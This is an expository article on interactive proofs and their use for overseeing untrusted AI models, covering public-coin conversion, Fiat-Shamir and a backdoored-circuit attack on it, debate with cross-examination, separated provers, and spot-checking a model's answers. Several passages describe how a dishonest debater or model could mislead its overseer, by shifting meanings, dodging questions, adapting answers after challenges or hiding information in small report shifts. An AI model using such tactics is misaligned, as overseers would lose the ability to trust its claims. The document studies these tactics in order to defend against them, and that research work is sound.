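An interactive proof has public coins if the verifier's message in each round shows every coin it tossed in that round, and private coins if the verifier may keep some of them hidden. Sudan and Glasser (2007), in *6.841 Advanced Complexity Theory*, list this choice among the details of the definition that look flexible. Sum-check has public coins, because the verifier's challenges are its coin tosses. Even with public coins, the prover can't see a round's coins in advance, because the verifier tosses them only when that round begins.

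Some protocols seem to depend on the verifier keeping its random choices secret. Arnon and Rothblum, in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, use the classic example of two graphs. The prover claims that the graphs differ, meaning that no renumbering of the vertices turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one graph at random, renumbers its vertices at random, shows the result to the prover and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a capable prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from the numbering, either one could have produced the result, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. A prover who saw the verifier's random choices would know the answer in both cases.

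The verifier can check the same claim without keeping secrets, by counting possible messages. Suppose each graph has six vertices and no symmetries. There are 720 ways to number six vertices, so the verifier could have sent 1,440 different messages if the graphs differ, but only 720 if they are the same. The prover has to show that there are 1,440. The verifier openly picks a random target number and a random hash function, a rule that assigns each message a number from 1 to 2,048. The prover must then produce a message that the function assigns the target number, along with the choice of graph and the renumbering that produce it.

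If there are 720 possible messages, such a message exists at most 35.2% of the time (720/2,048). If there are 1,440, it exists at least 45.6% of the time, provided the function comes from a suitable family. A few hundred repetitions are enough to tell the two cases apart. Seeing the coins doesn't help the prover, because it cannot invent messages that the verifier could not have sent.

Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, showed that this kind of argument works for every interactive proof. Any private-coin proof with *t* rounds can be turned into a public-coin proof with at most *t* + 2 rounds. Leshkowitz draws the lesson that the verifier can test the prover with random questions that hide nothing, and doesn't need clever questions that hide something.

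In general, a verifier's messages are not all equally likely. Goldwasser and Sipser grouped them into clusters by how many sequences of coin tosses support each one, and had the verifier draw from the heaviest cluster. Each round of this shrinks the gap between completeness and soundness error by a factor that grows with the length of the claim, so the original protocol must start with a large gap. Leshkowitz analysed a variant in which the verifier picks a cluster with probability proportional to its weight. This reduces the loss per round to a constant factor, and Leshkowitz proved that some constant loss is unavoidable with this method.

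The public version of the graph protocol requires more work from the honest prover. In the secret version, the prover only has to recognize which graph it is looking at, but in the public version it has to search the possible messages for one that hits the target. With 20 vertices, there are about 4.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible messages. Arnon and Rothblum note that Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion slows the honest prover down by more than any polynomial factor.

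Vadhan proved that, if one-way functions exist, this is unavoidable for conversions that use the original prover and verifier only by running them. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography relies on them. Arnon and Rothblum extended the result to proofs whose honest prover runs in polynomial time. They also proved a rough converse: if one-way functions of a certain type do not exist, proofs of this kind have efficient public-coin versions, as long as their initial soundness error is small enough.

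The impossibility results rest on protocols designed to be hard to convert, so many natural protocols may still be convertible. Arnon and Rothblum show that the honest prover can stay efficient if it can estimate how many sequences of coin tosses fit a partial conversation. This is always possible when the verifier tosses very few coins, because the prover can try every sequence. They used the method to build a public-coin check that a large graph is bipartite, meaning its vertices split into two groups with edges only between the groups.

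The amount of computation a prover needs matters for oversight because an AI model has limited computing power. A proof that random questions can replace secret ones when the model has unlimited time is of little use to an overseer whose model has limited time. Protocols like sum-check avoid this difficulty because their questions are random from the start.

### Why many rounds seem necessary

A verifier can sometimes reveal several challenges together if it demands more from the prover. In the example with the false sum of 10, suppose the verifier reveals two possible first challenges, 3 and 8, and demands a single first line for both. The liar can no longer succeed in the first round, because the only line with the true values at both points is 5*X* + 2, and its sum is 9.

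But the prover must now separately defend two claims, one about *x*<sub>1</sub> = 3 and another about *x*<sub>1</sub> = 8. Each claim needs two second challenges, and each of those needs two third challenges. The verifier ends up evaluating *g* at eight points, as many as there were terms in the original sum. With 30 variables, it would evaluate *g* at 1,073,741,824 points.

Babai and Moran's theorems on collapsing rounds swap rounds in a similar way for longer messages. Suppose the prover sends a 10-bit message before each challenge, and any false message survives a random challenge with probability at most 1/3. The verifier could instead send 20 random challenges first and ask for one 10-bit message that survives them all. There are 1,024 such messages, and each false one survives all 20 challenges with probability at most 3<sup>−20</sup>, so the chance that some false message works is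 at most 1,024 / 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3 in 10 million.

Leshkowitz (2022), in *Round Complexity Versus Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs*, credits Babai with proving that any public-coin protocol with a constant number of rounds can shrink to two messages, a random challenge and a reply. Babai and Moran then showed that the number of rounds can fall by any constant factor, even when it grows with the length of the claim. Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion of private-coin protocols into public-coin ones extends these results to private coins. Messages stay a manageable length if the round reduction is repeated a constant number of times, but nobody knows how to repeat it often enough to turn a protocol like sum-check, which has one round per variable, into a constant-round protocol for every problem in PSPACE.

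Most theorists think that a constant number of rounds is not always enough, but this belief rests on an unproved conjecture. A claim has a two-message public-coin proof when nearly every challenge has a reply that passes. Such claims lie on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes in which each level allows one more alternation between "for every" and "there is". If a constant number of rounds were always enough, the second level would contain all of PSPACE and the hierarchy would end there. The conjecture is that it does not end there, and proving this would be at least as hard as proving that P differs from PSPACE. The conjecture is different from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve, so results against that hypothesis do not affect it.

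A verifier that tosses *r* coins in all may spend many rounds on questions that each reveal very little about them. Leshkowitz showed that a public-coin protocol can do the same job in on the order of *r*/log *r* rounds, with about as many coins and perfect completeness. In each round the prover lists likely ways for the conversation to continue, sometimes several exchanges ahead, and states how probable each one is. The verifier picks one at random according to those probabilities. A prover who exaggerates the probability of a favourable continuation makes the verifier more likely to pick it, and then has a larger lie to defend. At the end of the conversation, the verifier can check the last stated probability directly.

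Someone questioning a live prover can therefore make the questions independent of the answers by adding only two rounds, if the prover can do the extra work. But asking all the questions at once may lose almost everything the verifier gained from the conversation.

### Replacing the questioner with a hash function

The questions in a public-coin protocol are only random numbers, so in 1986 Fiat and Shamir proposed replacing the questioner with a public hash function. The prover computes each challenge itself by hashing the claim and everything it has written so far. In the sum-check example, the first challenge would be the hash of the polynomial, the claimed sum and the first line. The second would be the hash of all that plus the second line. The prover can write the whole conversation alone, and anyone can check it later by recomputing the hashes.

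The prover still has to choose its first line before it can compute the first challenge, and if it changes the line, the challenge changes too. But it can now try again in private. There are 100 false lines with the sum 10 that cross the true line, and a liar can hash them one after another until the challenge falls on the crossing point. In the field of 101 elements, this works about 63% of the time in the first round alone and almost certainly over three rounds. In a field with 2<sup>128</sup> elements, a liar who makes 2<sup>60</sup> attempts succeeds with a probability of about 2<sup>−68</sup>. Soundness now holds only against provers with limited computing power. Theorists call such a protocol an argument, and reserve the word "proof" for protocols that are sound against any prover.

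The hash has to cover the statement being proved and everything the prover has sent so far. If it covers the claimed sum but not the first line, the liar can learn that the challenge is 3 before choosing that line, and then send 25*X* + 43. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) note in *How to Prove False Statements* that some real systems left the statement out of the hash, which attackers could exploit.

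Even with a complete hash, the method's security is hard to prove. Pointcheval and Stern showed that it is sound for protocols with a constant number of rounds if the hash function behaves like a random function. But a real hash function is a short program that an attacker can read and run. According to *Fiat-Shamir for Bounded-Depth Adversaries*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, cryptographers have built special hash functions that keep the method sound for many interactive proofs, including sum-check and GKR, under cryptographic assumptions. For arguments the question is largely open, and Goldwasser and Kalai constructed arguments for which every hash function fails. Chen, Chen and colleagues show that similar failures persist even when the cheating prover is limited to very shallow circuits, which can do only a few steps in sequence.

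Until 2025 the known failures involved protocols that someone had designed to fail. Khovratovich and colleagues attacked a protocol that people use. In it, the prover shows that some secret input makes a given circuit produce a given output. The protocol combines GKR with a commitment, a short string that binds the prover to the secret input without revealing it. The live version is sound, but the attack works on the version with a hash function, whichever one its designers choose.

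The idea already works for a circuit whose output is two numbers. The verifier treats them as the values of a line at 0 and 1, and tests that line at a challenge *r*, which it gets from the hash. The liar claims that the output is (0, 0), whose line is zero everywhere. But the liar has built the circuit to compute *r* by running the hash function itself, and to output (*r*, *r* − 1). The line through these values is *r* − *X*, which is zero only at *X* = *r*. The claim is false for every secret input, since *r* and *r* − 1 cannot both be 0, but the claimed line and the real one agree at *r*, the only point the verifier tests. The liar can then answer the remaining questions honestly. This is the same trick as 25*X* + 43, except that the liar adapts the computation, rather than the message, to the challenge.

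Khovratovich and colleagues also show how to put a backdoor into an ordinary circuit. For any circuit with enough room for a secret input, and any output the attacker chooses, they construct a second circuit that computes the same function but lets the attacker prove that output, whether or not it is correct. Testing what the circuit does would not reveal the backdoor. The security of the method therefore depends on how the circuit is written, and a backdoor in a complicated circuit could be very hard to spot. The company Polyhedra, whose system Expander uses a protocol of this type, introduced countermeasures after hearing about the attack.

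The attack works only if the protocol allows circuits deep enough to compute the hash function and the commitment. In the basic version, the attacker also needs to know both before choosing the circuit. Versions with a fixed circuit need a very deep circuit or further assumptions. Khovratovich and colleagues do not expect the attack to work on very simple circuits that have one standard form. It also does not affect the special hash functions that cryptographers have built for interactive proofs.

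Opinions differ on how much the attack matters in practice. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the result exciting in theory but still highly contrived, and predicts no practical break, though it accepts that the attack rules out a general proof of security. Khovratovich and colleagues reply in effect that circuits containing these hash functions are common, because some systems use one proof to check another. The risk probably depends on who supplies the circuit. The attack poses little risk to an overseer who writes a short program and asks a model to prove its output, but letting the model write the program as well gives it the freedom the attack requires.

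Replacing the questioner also adds assumptions that new discoveries can overturn. Guan and colleagues doubt that scalable oversight should rest on unproved cryptographic assumptions while AI systems are testing them. They cite recent AI results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a faster algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. The algorithm works only if those results are correct, but much public-key cryptography depends on the problem being hard. The live version of sum-check needs no such assumption, and its bound on the chance of accepting a false claim holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

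## Cross-examination: putting questions to separate copies of a debater

The sum-check protocol remains sound even though the prover remembers earlier questions, because a polynomial has only one value at each point and the verifier checks the last value itself. But a claim in ordinary language can have several meanings, so a dishonest debater who remembers earlier questions can wait to see which part of an argument is attacked and then choose the meaning that defends it.

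A team at OpenAI ran into this problem in the second half of 2019, while staging debates between people. To address it, they adopted a rule called cross-examination, described in *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues). The rule lets a debater question a copy of the opponent that knows nothing of what has happened since an earlier point in the debate.

### Shifting the meaning of a claim

The human debaters stood in for AI systems that know more than their judge. They argued about short, tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one by whatever means worked. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time while spending at most ten minutes reading and deciding.

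Free-form debates fell short of this, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. The team therefore structured the debates. Each debater had to support a position with two to four claims, all within 250 characters, and each new round addressed one disputed point from the previous round. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest point.

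The new format made questions harder to dodge, but 250 characters leave little room for definitions. One debate was about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sits lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

Suppose the iceberg weighs 900 kilograms, so that it displaces 900 litres, and a 100-litre bubble lies below the waterline. At first the 900 litres consist of 800 litres of ice and 100 litres of air. Once the air has gone and water has filled the hole, the ice sinks until 900 litres of it lie below the waterline. The ice now displaces more water than before, but the total is the same and the water level does not move. The argument seems to work only because "the iceberg" can mean two things:

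| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would such an increase make the tub overflow? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes, from 800 to 900 litres | No, because water fills the space the air has left |
| The ice and the air together | No, it stays at 900 litres | Yes |

Neither meaning of "the iceberg" supports both steps, but the liar can switch between them. If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the liar says the phrase meant the ice alone. If the honest debater denies that water would spill over, the liar says it meant the whole object. People often call this trick a motte-and-bailey argument, in which the speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

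An honest debater can explain the switch, but then the judge has to follow two readings of a phrase across two steps of an argument. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably. The judge also can't rule against whoever speaks ambiguously, because with so few characters the honest debater will say ambiguous things too.

### The rule, step by step

1. A debater chooses something that the opponent wrote earlier, which may be a claim, an objection or an answer to a previous cross-examination.
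2. Whoever runs the debate makes a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing those words.
3. The debater asks the copy a question of at most 200 characters, and the copy answers in at most 200.
4. The debater may ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to use.
5. The judge sees the chosen question and answer, which take the place of an argument in that round.

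The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends no time on unproductive exchanges. In their December 2020 report *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano stress that the copy does not know which branch of the argument the debate later followed.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a copy of the liar whether the displacement refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. If the copy says the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the inference from this to the water spilling. If it says both, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. Either way, the judge can check the copy's answer when the liar tries to change the meaning.

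Barnes and colleagues also illustrate the rule with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. There are eight, but the dishonest debater says nine. The dispute narrows to the numbers up to 10, where there are four primes and the dishonest debater claims five. The debater counts three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two primes in that range, 5 and 7, but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, no number is counted twice, but the range contains only one prime, 7.

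Before objecting, the honest debater asks a copy to define the phrase using the symbols <, > and =. The copy replies that the phrase means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then disputes the second count, and the judge only has to look for primes among the numbers from 6 to 10. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have disputed the step that adds the two counts together.

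A liar could let its copies give different answers to a question with two possible answers. If each copy gives one of the answers at least half the time, that answer will appear at least once among ten copies with a probability above 99.9%, so the honest debater can almost always quote it. If each copy is equally likely to give either answer, both will appear with a probability of 99.8%, and the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The liar must therefore either take a flawed position or visibly fail to take one.

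### Why the honest debater still needs follow-ups

When each question goes to a separate copy, the answers can't depend on the other questions, but the questioner's best next move still depends on the answers. In the debate about primes, the honest debater could have planned the question about "between" in advance, but not the choice of which claim to dispute. A list fixed in advance would also need a question for every phrase that might turn out to be ambiguous. For example, Barnes and colleagues found several possible meanings of "the displacement due to the iceberg", which differed over whether the air counts, whether to measure volume or weight, and whether the iceberg displaces only water or also air.

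A saved copy that answers consistently works like a written record that the dishonest debater can no longer change. As with the alphabetical list of speakers, each answer shows where to look next, while a list of questions fixed in advance may have to cover every place where the search could end. Saved copies also relax the timing rule that sum-check relies on. In an ordinary conversation, the honest debater would have to ask for every definition before revealing which step it doubted. With a saved copy, it can ask afterwards and still get an answer that the challenge has not influenced.

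### From PSPACE to NEXP

In the theory of debate, a judge with polynomial time can read only a transcript of polynomial length. A computer with polynomial memory can search all such transcripts, as it can with a single prover, so ordinary debate cannot decide problems outside PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues argue that the ambiguity in their physics debates is a practical form of this limit.

Suppose the dispute is about a computation with 2<sup>100</sup> steps, and a liar falsely claims that it ends in state *C*. If each state of the computer's memory is short enough to write out, the liar has to give the state at the halfway point. At least one half must then contain an error, and the honest debater picks a half that does. After 100 rounds of halving, the debaters disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

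Now suppose each state has a million bits and the debaters have room to mention only a thousand, so they can describe states but can't write them out. This may not matter much in the first round. If only one halfway state would lead to *C*, that state must differ from the true halfway state in at least one bit. The honest debater can ask for that bit and use the answer to choose a half.

A few rounds later, however, the debaters have only described the states at the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch. Even if the liar has revealed a thousand of the middle state's million bits, the rest are still undetermined. Many ways of filling them in may agree with some version of the beginning, and many others with some version of the end, although none agrees with both. Whichever half the honest debater attacks, the liar can fill in the missing bits to make that half correct. When the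 states are exponentially large, no polynomial number of questions can force the liar to commit to a single middle state.

Cross-examination changes this, because the honest debater can ask for any bit of any state from a copy saved at the start. Each copy sees only one question, so its usual answer depends only on which bit the question is about. These answers form a complete table of the computation, even though nobody has written it down. The table begins with the correct starting state and ends with the false state *C*, so some step in it does not follow from the one before.

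At each round, the honest debater chooses the half of the table that contains this step. After 100 rounds, only this step is left, and it involves only a few bits. If the liar reports these bits as they appear in the table, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If the liar changes a bit, the honest debater asks several copies of the liar from the start of the debate for the same bit and shows the judge an answer that contradicts the new one.

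The table can hold an exponentially long proof as well as an exponential-time computation. Imagine a conference with 2<sup>100</sup> sessions, where a short program determines which sessions share a speaker. One debater falsely claims that three time slots are enough to avoid every clash. In an ordinary debate, when the opponent asks for the slots of two sessions that share a speaker, the liar can remember the first answer and name a different slot for the second. If the opponent puts the questions to separate copies, the copies' usual answers form a fixed timetable. That timetable must contain a clash, which the opponent can show to the judge.

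If a valid timetable exists, an honest debater can defend it safely as long as all its copies use the same one, such as the first in alphabetical order. Every problem in NEXP can be recast as a question about such a timetable, so debate with cross-examination can settle all of them under perfect play.

### Provers who cannot compare notes

Complexity theorists had already found that separation gives a verifier the same increase in power. If a verifier with polynomial time can question several provers who are unable to communicate with each other, it can settle the class of problems called MIP, for multi-prover interactive proofs. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that

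MIP = NEXP.

*Two prover perfect zero knowledge for MIP* (2024) sets this next to IP = PSPACE, the corresponding result for one prover.

A small example shows the effect of separation. Suppose Lee has to speak at three sessions, and two models claim that two time slots are enough for all three. The organizer picks two of the sessions at random and asks the first model for their slots. The organizer then asks the second model for the slot of one of those two sessions, chosen at random. The organizer rejects the claim if the first model puts both sessions in the same slot or if the two models disagree.

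Whatever the second model plans to answer, it must put at least two of the three sessions in the same slot. The organizer picks that pair a third of the time. The first model must name different slots to avoid immediate rejection, so it disagrees with the second model about one of the two sessions, and the organizer asks about that session half the time. The models therefore fail each run with a probability of at least 1/6, and their chance of surviving 50 runs is at most about 1 in 9,000. A single model that received both questions would repeat its earlier answer and never fail.

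Questioning separate copies helps only because it stops a debater from basing its answers on earlier exchanges. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Fortnow and colleagues that a verifier can settle the same problems by questioning a single prover without memory as by questioning several provers. A saved copy that sees each question on its own is such a prover. The copies may still share a false story, as the two models may agree on a timetable before the organizer arrives, but this doesn't help them because the story contains the flaw.

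With 2<sup>100</sup> sessions and a single clash, a random pair of sessions would almost never reveal the clash. Babai, Fortnow and Lund's proof deals with this by making the provers encode their answers as polynomials, much as in sum-check, so that a false claim causes errors in many places. The verifier then needs no follow-up questions, because Feige and Lovász showed that it can send one question to each of two provers at the same time. Debate uses no such encoding because the opponent looks for the clash. The opponent needs to choose its moves adaptively, but the debaters can also argue about steps that only a person can judge.

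Czerner and colleagues built a working protocol with separated provers that checks that a logical formula has no solution when the proof is too long for the verifier to read. On formulas with up to 250 variables, the verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than a conventional checker, while the provers took about 150 times as long as a standard solver. They warn that a verifier cannot tell whether two provers are independent or whether a prover has no memory. In their view, such protocols can provide safety but are unsuitable where security is needed.

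An overseer who runs the language model decides what the model sees. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define cross-examination as questioning independent copies that do not communicate. They write that an overseer can do this by running the same model several times or by deleting the earlier messages from its input. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit itself. The wording of a question can still reveal what the overseer deleted.

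### Objections and replies

A copy might evade a question by refusing to answer or by saying that neither meaning is quite right. Barnes and colleagues reply that the honest debater can rephrase the question and then show the judge that the opponent keeps dodging it. A liar also has to make specific claims at some point to argue for anything, and should not be able to rely on a claim that a copy would neither affirm nor deny. Barnes and colleagues admit that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

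Honest copies may also disagree if a question is confusing enough. A commenter on the writeup raised this problem with a stricter rule for human teams, under which a team loses if two members answer a yes-or-no question differently. A dishonest team could then win by asking an abstruse, irrelevant question. Another commenter preferred to have a person compare the answers and treat "dog" and "canine" as the same where the difference doesn't matter. Under the original rule, the judge decides how much a contradiction counts.

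This does not help when the question is both difficult and relevant. Suppose an honest copy gives a careless answer 5% of the time. A dishonest opponent who can ask the question ten times and show the judge only one answer will get at least one careless answer about 40% of the time. If the judge saw all ten answers, they could tell that the careless one was a slip, but they would have more to read.

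**Unstable training.** Barnes and colleagues compare cross-examination to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another. Teammates must make the same move or lose, but they can't agree on one in secret. If a team settles on rock, the other team can predict this and play paper. If the teammates choose at random, they match only a third of the time. Likewise, a lying debater's copies must give consistent answers that the opponent, who is also a copy, can't predict.

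The team thought that the formal version of this game has no equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player would want to abandon. They warned that training models this way might produce strange or unstable behaviour, and they offered no remedy. An honest debater doesn't need to be unpredictable, so the problem may disappear once both debaters have learned to be honest, but training would first have to make them honest.

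The judge's instructions may also make learning harder. Judges assume that at least one debater is completely honest, so a model that lies less than its opponent gets no clear reward for doing so. One commenter replied that the debater who lies more often will usually be caught first, so training would still favor lying less.

**Predicting the other debater.** The NEXP argument relies on the assumption that the honest debater knows what the liar's copies would say about every part of the computation, because both debaters are copies of the same model. A commenter objected that copies can think about different things, so two copies racing to solve separate puzzles would know little about each other's. The reply was that the debaters could share internal computations as well as trained parameters, like two outputs of a single network, though the details were uncertain.

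In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can do without this assumption by asking questions. It can't ask about every state in a table with 2<sup>100</sup> states, so there it needs another way to know where the false step is. Barnes and Christiano acknowledged in 2020 that the PSPACE and NEXP results both assume debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the randomized version of NP, and a dishonest debater can make obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find.

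Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can win honestly and still influence the judge by choosing what else the judge learns. They study a protocol from Brown-Cohen et al. (2023) in which one debater reports a probability at each step, such as how likely people are to find a flaw in a given study. The opponent can stop the debate and ask the judge to check a report, but the judge rejects the report only if it is off by more than a set margin.

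A debater can therefore shift its reports slightly, always within the margin, to convey something unrelated to the question. Each round's shift conveys very little, but the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the verdict stays correct. Holland and colleagues propose comparing the reports with human judgment over several rounds to catch persistent shifts. This requires more checking and reduces what the debater can convey, but is not guaranteed to eliminate it.

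### What people and language models have tried

Beth Barnes, who led the human experiments, said on the podcast AXRP in April 2021 that saving earlier copies of a debater was one of the things that made debate feel "a lot more promising" to the team. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team devised two substitutes for saved copies.

In the first method, called backtracking, the debaters return to an earlier point whenever an answer surprises the debater who asked. The debater who gave the answer commits to it, and the other may then choose different moves from that point on. If a debate ends without backtracking, each side has correctly predicted every answer it wanted to use, which has the same effect as a commitment made at the start. The method depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep finding reasons to go back.

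The second substitute uses teams of two. The debaters are A and B, and their partners, A\* and B\*, leave the room. If A suspects that B has adapted an answer to the course of the debate, B\* reads the debate only up to the relevant statement and answers the same question. A\* then sees both answers and the whole debate, and A's team wins if A\* can tell which answer came from B\*. B can guard against this by writing B\* clear notes about what each statement means.

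One commenter noticed that A\* has a 50% chance of guessing right, so any team whose chance of winning had fallen below half would benefit from calling for this test. The commenter argued that a team that calls for the test without good reason should have almost no chance of winning it. *Debate update* describes a simpler version in which the partner, who has seen only the earlier part of the debate, answers the cross-examination questions directly.

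Barnes and colleagues wrote in their first report that they had not tested the team method. They wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples, but they did not report how often judges were right with and without it. The 2020 update lists backtracking and team debate as solutions to the problem of cross-examining people, but it gives no separate results for either. The evidence from people is therefore limited to worked examples and the team's impressions.

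No published experiment appears to have tested the 2019 rule with language models, although they are much easier to copy than people. Searching for one is harder because papers use "cross-examination" to mean different things. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2026 paper on how much of a debate a judge must read uses it for the single-step challenge, in which one debater carries out a computation and the other disputes one step of it.

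The closest work with language models is a protocol in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), in which a weaker model, the verifier, learns to question two stronger models, the provers, over separate channels. For example, the verifier could send part of one prover's program to the other and compare their answers. In theory, the protocol can decide any problem in NEXP. Hammond and Adam-Day tested a range of protocols on a toy graph problem and on checking computer code with language models. But the verifier asks the questions, and the second prover is not a saved copy of the first, so the experiments do not show whether a debater can expose a shift in meaning by questioning a saved copy of its opponent. Rewinding, which restores a single model to a saved state, does not require an opposing debater.

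## Checking one untrusted model by rewinding and random spot checks

Cross-examination relies on an opponent with an incentive to expose flaws. An overseer with a single untrusted model has no such opponent, but can rewind the model before asking it a question and can put a few of the task's questions directly to a human expert. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues showed that one prover can be enough for some tasks that depend on an expert's judgment. In October, Guan and colleagues used rewinding to make the check much more efficient.

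### Why sum-check breaks down when the task consults an expert

Sum-check already lets an overseer check a single prover without trusting it, but its last step can be a problem. In the three-variable example, the verifier could evaluate the polynomial at (3, 10, 7) because it had the formula. Suppose instead that the three variables, read as bits, pick one of eight clauses in a contract, and the value is 1 if a lawyer finds the clause acceptable and 0 if not. The lawyer can judge clause 101, but no clause corresponds to (3, 10, 7).

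Exactly one polynomial of degree at most one in each variable agrees with the lawyer's eight verdicts. Its value at (3, 10, 7) is a weighted sum of those verdicts, and none of the weights is zero, so the verifier would need all eight to compute it and would save nothing. The verifier can't take the value from the prover either, because a lying prover would supply whatever number makes the false sum pass.

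This is why IP = PSPACE does not relativize, meaning it does not hold for every oracle. Fortnow and Sipser had already constructed an oracle in 1988 for which interactive proofs with one prover cannot establish every claim of the form "no timetable without conflicts exists". MIP = NEXP, the theorem about separated provers, also does not hold for every oracle. Debate still works with any oracle because the judge only has to settle one concrete question at the end, such as whether clause 101 is acceptable, which a lawyer can answer.

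Both papers cite the view of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. This is a rule of thumb, and sum-check and GKR remain usable for tasks that involve no judgment, such as running a known program on known data.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no protocol with a single prover can efficiently check every task that consults an oracle. Chen and colleagues explain the intuition with unstable computations. Suppose a task puts 1,000 yes-or-no questions to the lawyer and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. A single false answer changes the output. An overseer who checks 300 answers at random will miss it 70% of the time, and must check all 1,000 to be certain of finding it. The impossibility result holds even if cheating provers have limited computing power. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*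 (2026) notes that researchers have avoided it by assuming either an honest opponent, as in debate, or a robust computation, and proposes its own construction as an alternative.

### Robust computations and the arithmetic of spot checks

A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Majority votes are often robust. If 700 of 1,000 reviewers approve a contract and the output is whether more than half approve, reversing the output takes 200 changed answers. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgment. People make mistakes, so an output that one mistaken answer could reverse would not mean much.

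Suppose a task is 1%-robust and a model claims a false output. Any list of answers that leads to this output must contain more than 1% false answers. Each random check then has a chance of more than 1% of hitting one, so the probability that 300 checks all miss is below

0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 4.9%.

In general, an overseer needs about (1/ε) ln(1/δ) checks to keep the probability of a miss at or below δ. This number does not depend on the total number of answers, so 300 checks work as well for ten million answers as for 10,000. Reducing the chance of a miss to 1 in 1,000 takes 688 checks. If the task is only 0.1%-robust, even a 5% chance of a miss takes 2,995 checks.

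The overseer draws these questions at random, independently of the model's output. Follow-up questions would not improve the bound. A dishonest model can place its false answers at random, so the true answers give no clue to where the false ones are, and the check ends when the overseer finds a false answer.

The arithmetic holds only if the model settles on its list before it learns which entries the overseer will check. The overseer also has to know that the listed questions are the ones the task requires, because otherwise the model could list true answers to easier questions. Finally, the answers have to lead to the claimed output. Once the answers are on the list, the rest of the task is pure calculation, which algebraic proofs can check, so the lawyer only has to judge real clauses.

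### Tasks whose questions depend on earlier answers

Chen and colleagues begin with tasks in which all the questions to the expert follow directly from the input. The model and the overseer run an interactive proof of proximity on the list of questions and answers. In this kind of proof, the verifier reads only a few entries of a long record and rejects, with high probability, any record that is far from every acceptable one. The overseer waits until the end to name the entries it wants to see, and the model supplies them. The overseer then asks the expert those questions and compares the answers. A GKR proof confirms that the questions are the ones the task generates.

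In this case the model does not need to commit to anything, because the input and the expert's judgment already determine the true list, and every entry the model shows must match it. If the claimed output is false, robustness means that the true list is far from every list that would produce that output, so the proof of proximity fails.

The protocol fails when the task's questions depend on earlier answers. In the timetable example, the questions to the venue depend on which mornings Lee is free, so the overseer cannot use GKR to confirm them from the input alone, and collecting everything the speakers said would be too much work for the overseer. Chen and colleagues work backwards. One proof of proximity checks the final output, and another checks the questions at each level, given the answers at the levels below. This leaves only the first-level questions, which the overseer can confirm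 with GKR.

A lying model can defeat this version without a further safeguard. The final output is robust, but the questions at an intermediate level may not be. A proof of proximity only guarantees that *some* list close to the speakers' true answers would lead to the venue questions the model showed. Many such lists may exist, each leading to different venue questions. The model can wait until the overseer asks to see particular venue questions, then pick a list that suits it.

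To prevent this, the model must first send a checksum of each level's list. The checksum is a short summary that always differs between two different lists if both are close to the true one.

For example, a model might send a three-bit checksum of seven yes-or-no answers, whose positions are numbered in binary from 001 to 111. Each bit records whether an odd number of the yes answers are at positions with a 1 in the corresponding binary digit. Changing the answer at position 101 flips the first and third bits, and changing any other answer flips a different combination. The true list and the seven lists that differ from it in one place therefore have eight different checksums, so at most one of these lists matches the bits the model sent. In every later proof, the model must also show that its list matches the checksum, so it cannot switch to another of the eight. The full protocol uses longer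 checksums that allow for more changes.

Each level of dependence makes the check more expensive. With *d* levels, Chen and colleagues allow each level a fraction ε/*d* of false answers so that the total stays within ε. The proof that covers only the first level then has to read on the order of *d*/ε entries, the proof that covers the first two levels half as many, and so on, which gives

(*d*/ε)(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/*d*).

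For ε = 1%, this is 100 for a task with one level and 2,929 for a task with ten levels, before multiplying by a further factor that sets the chance of error. The number of rounds and the overseer's computing time also grow in proportion to *d*.

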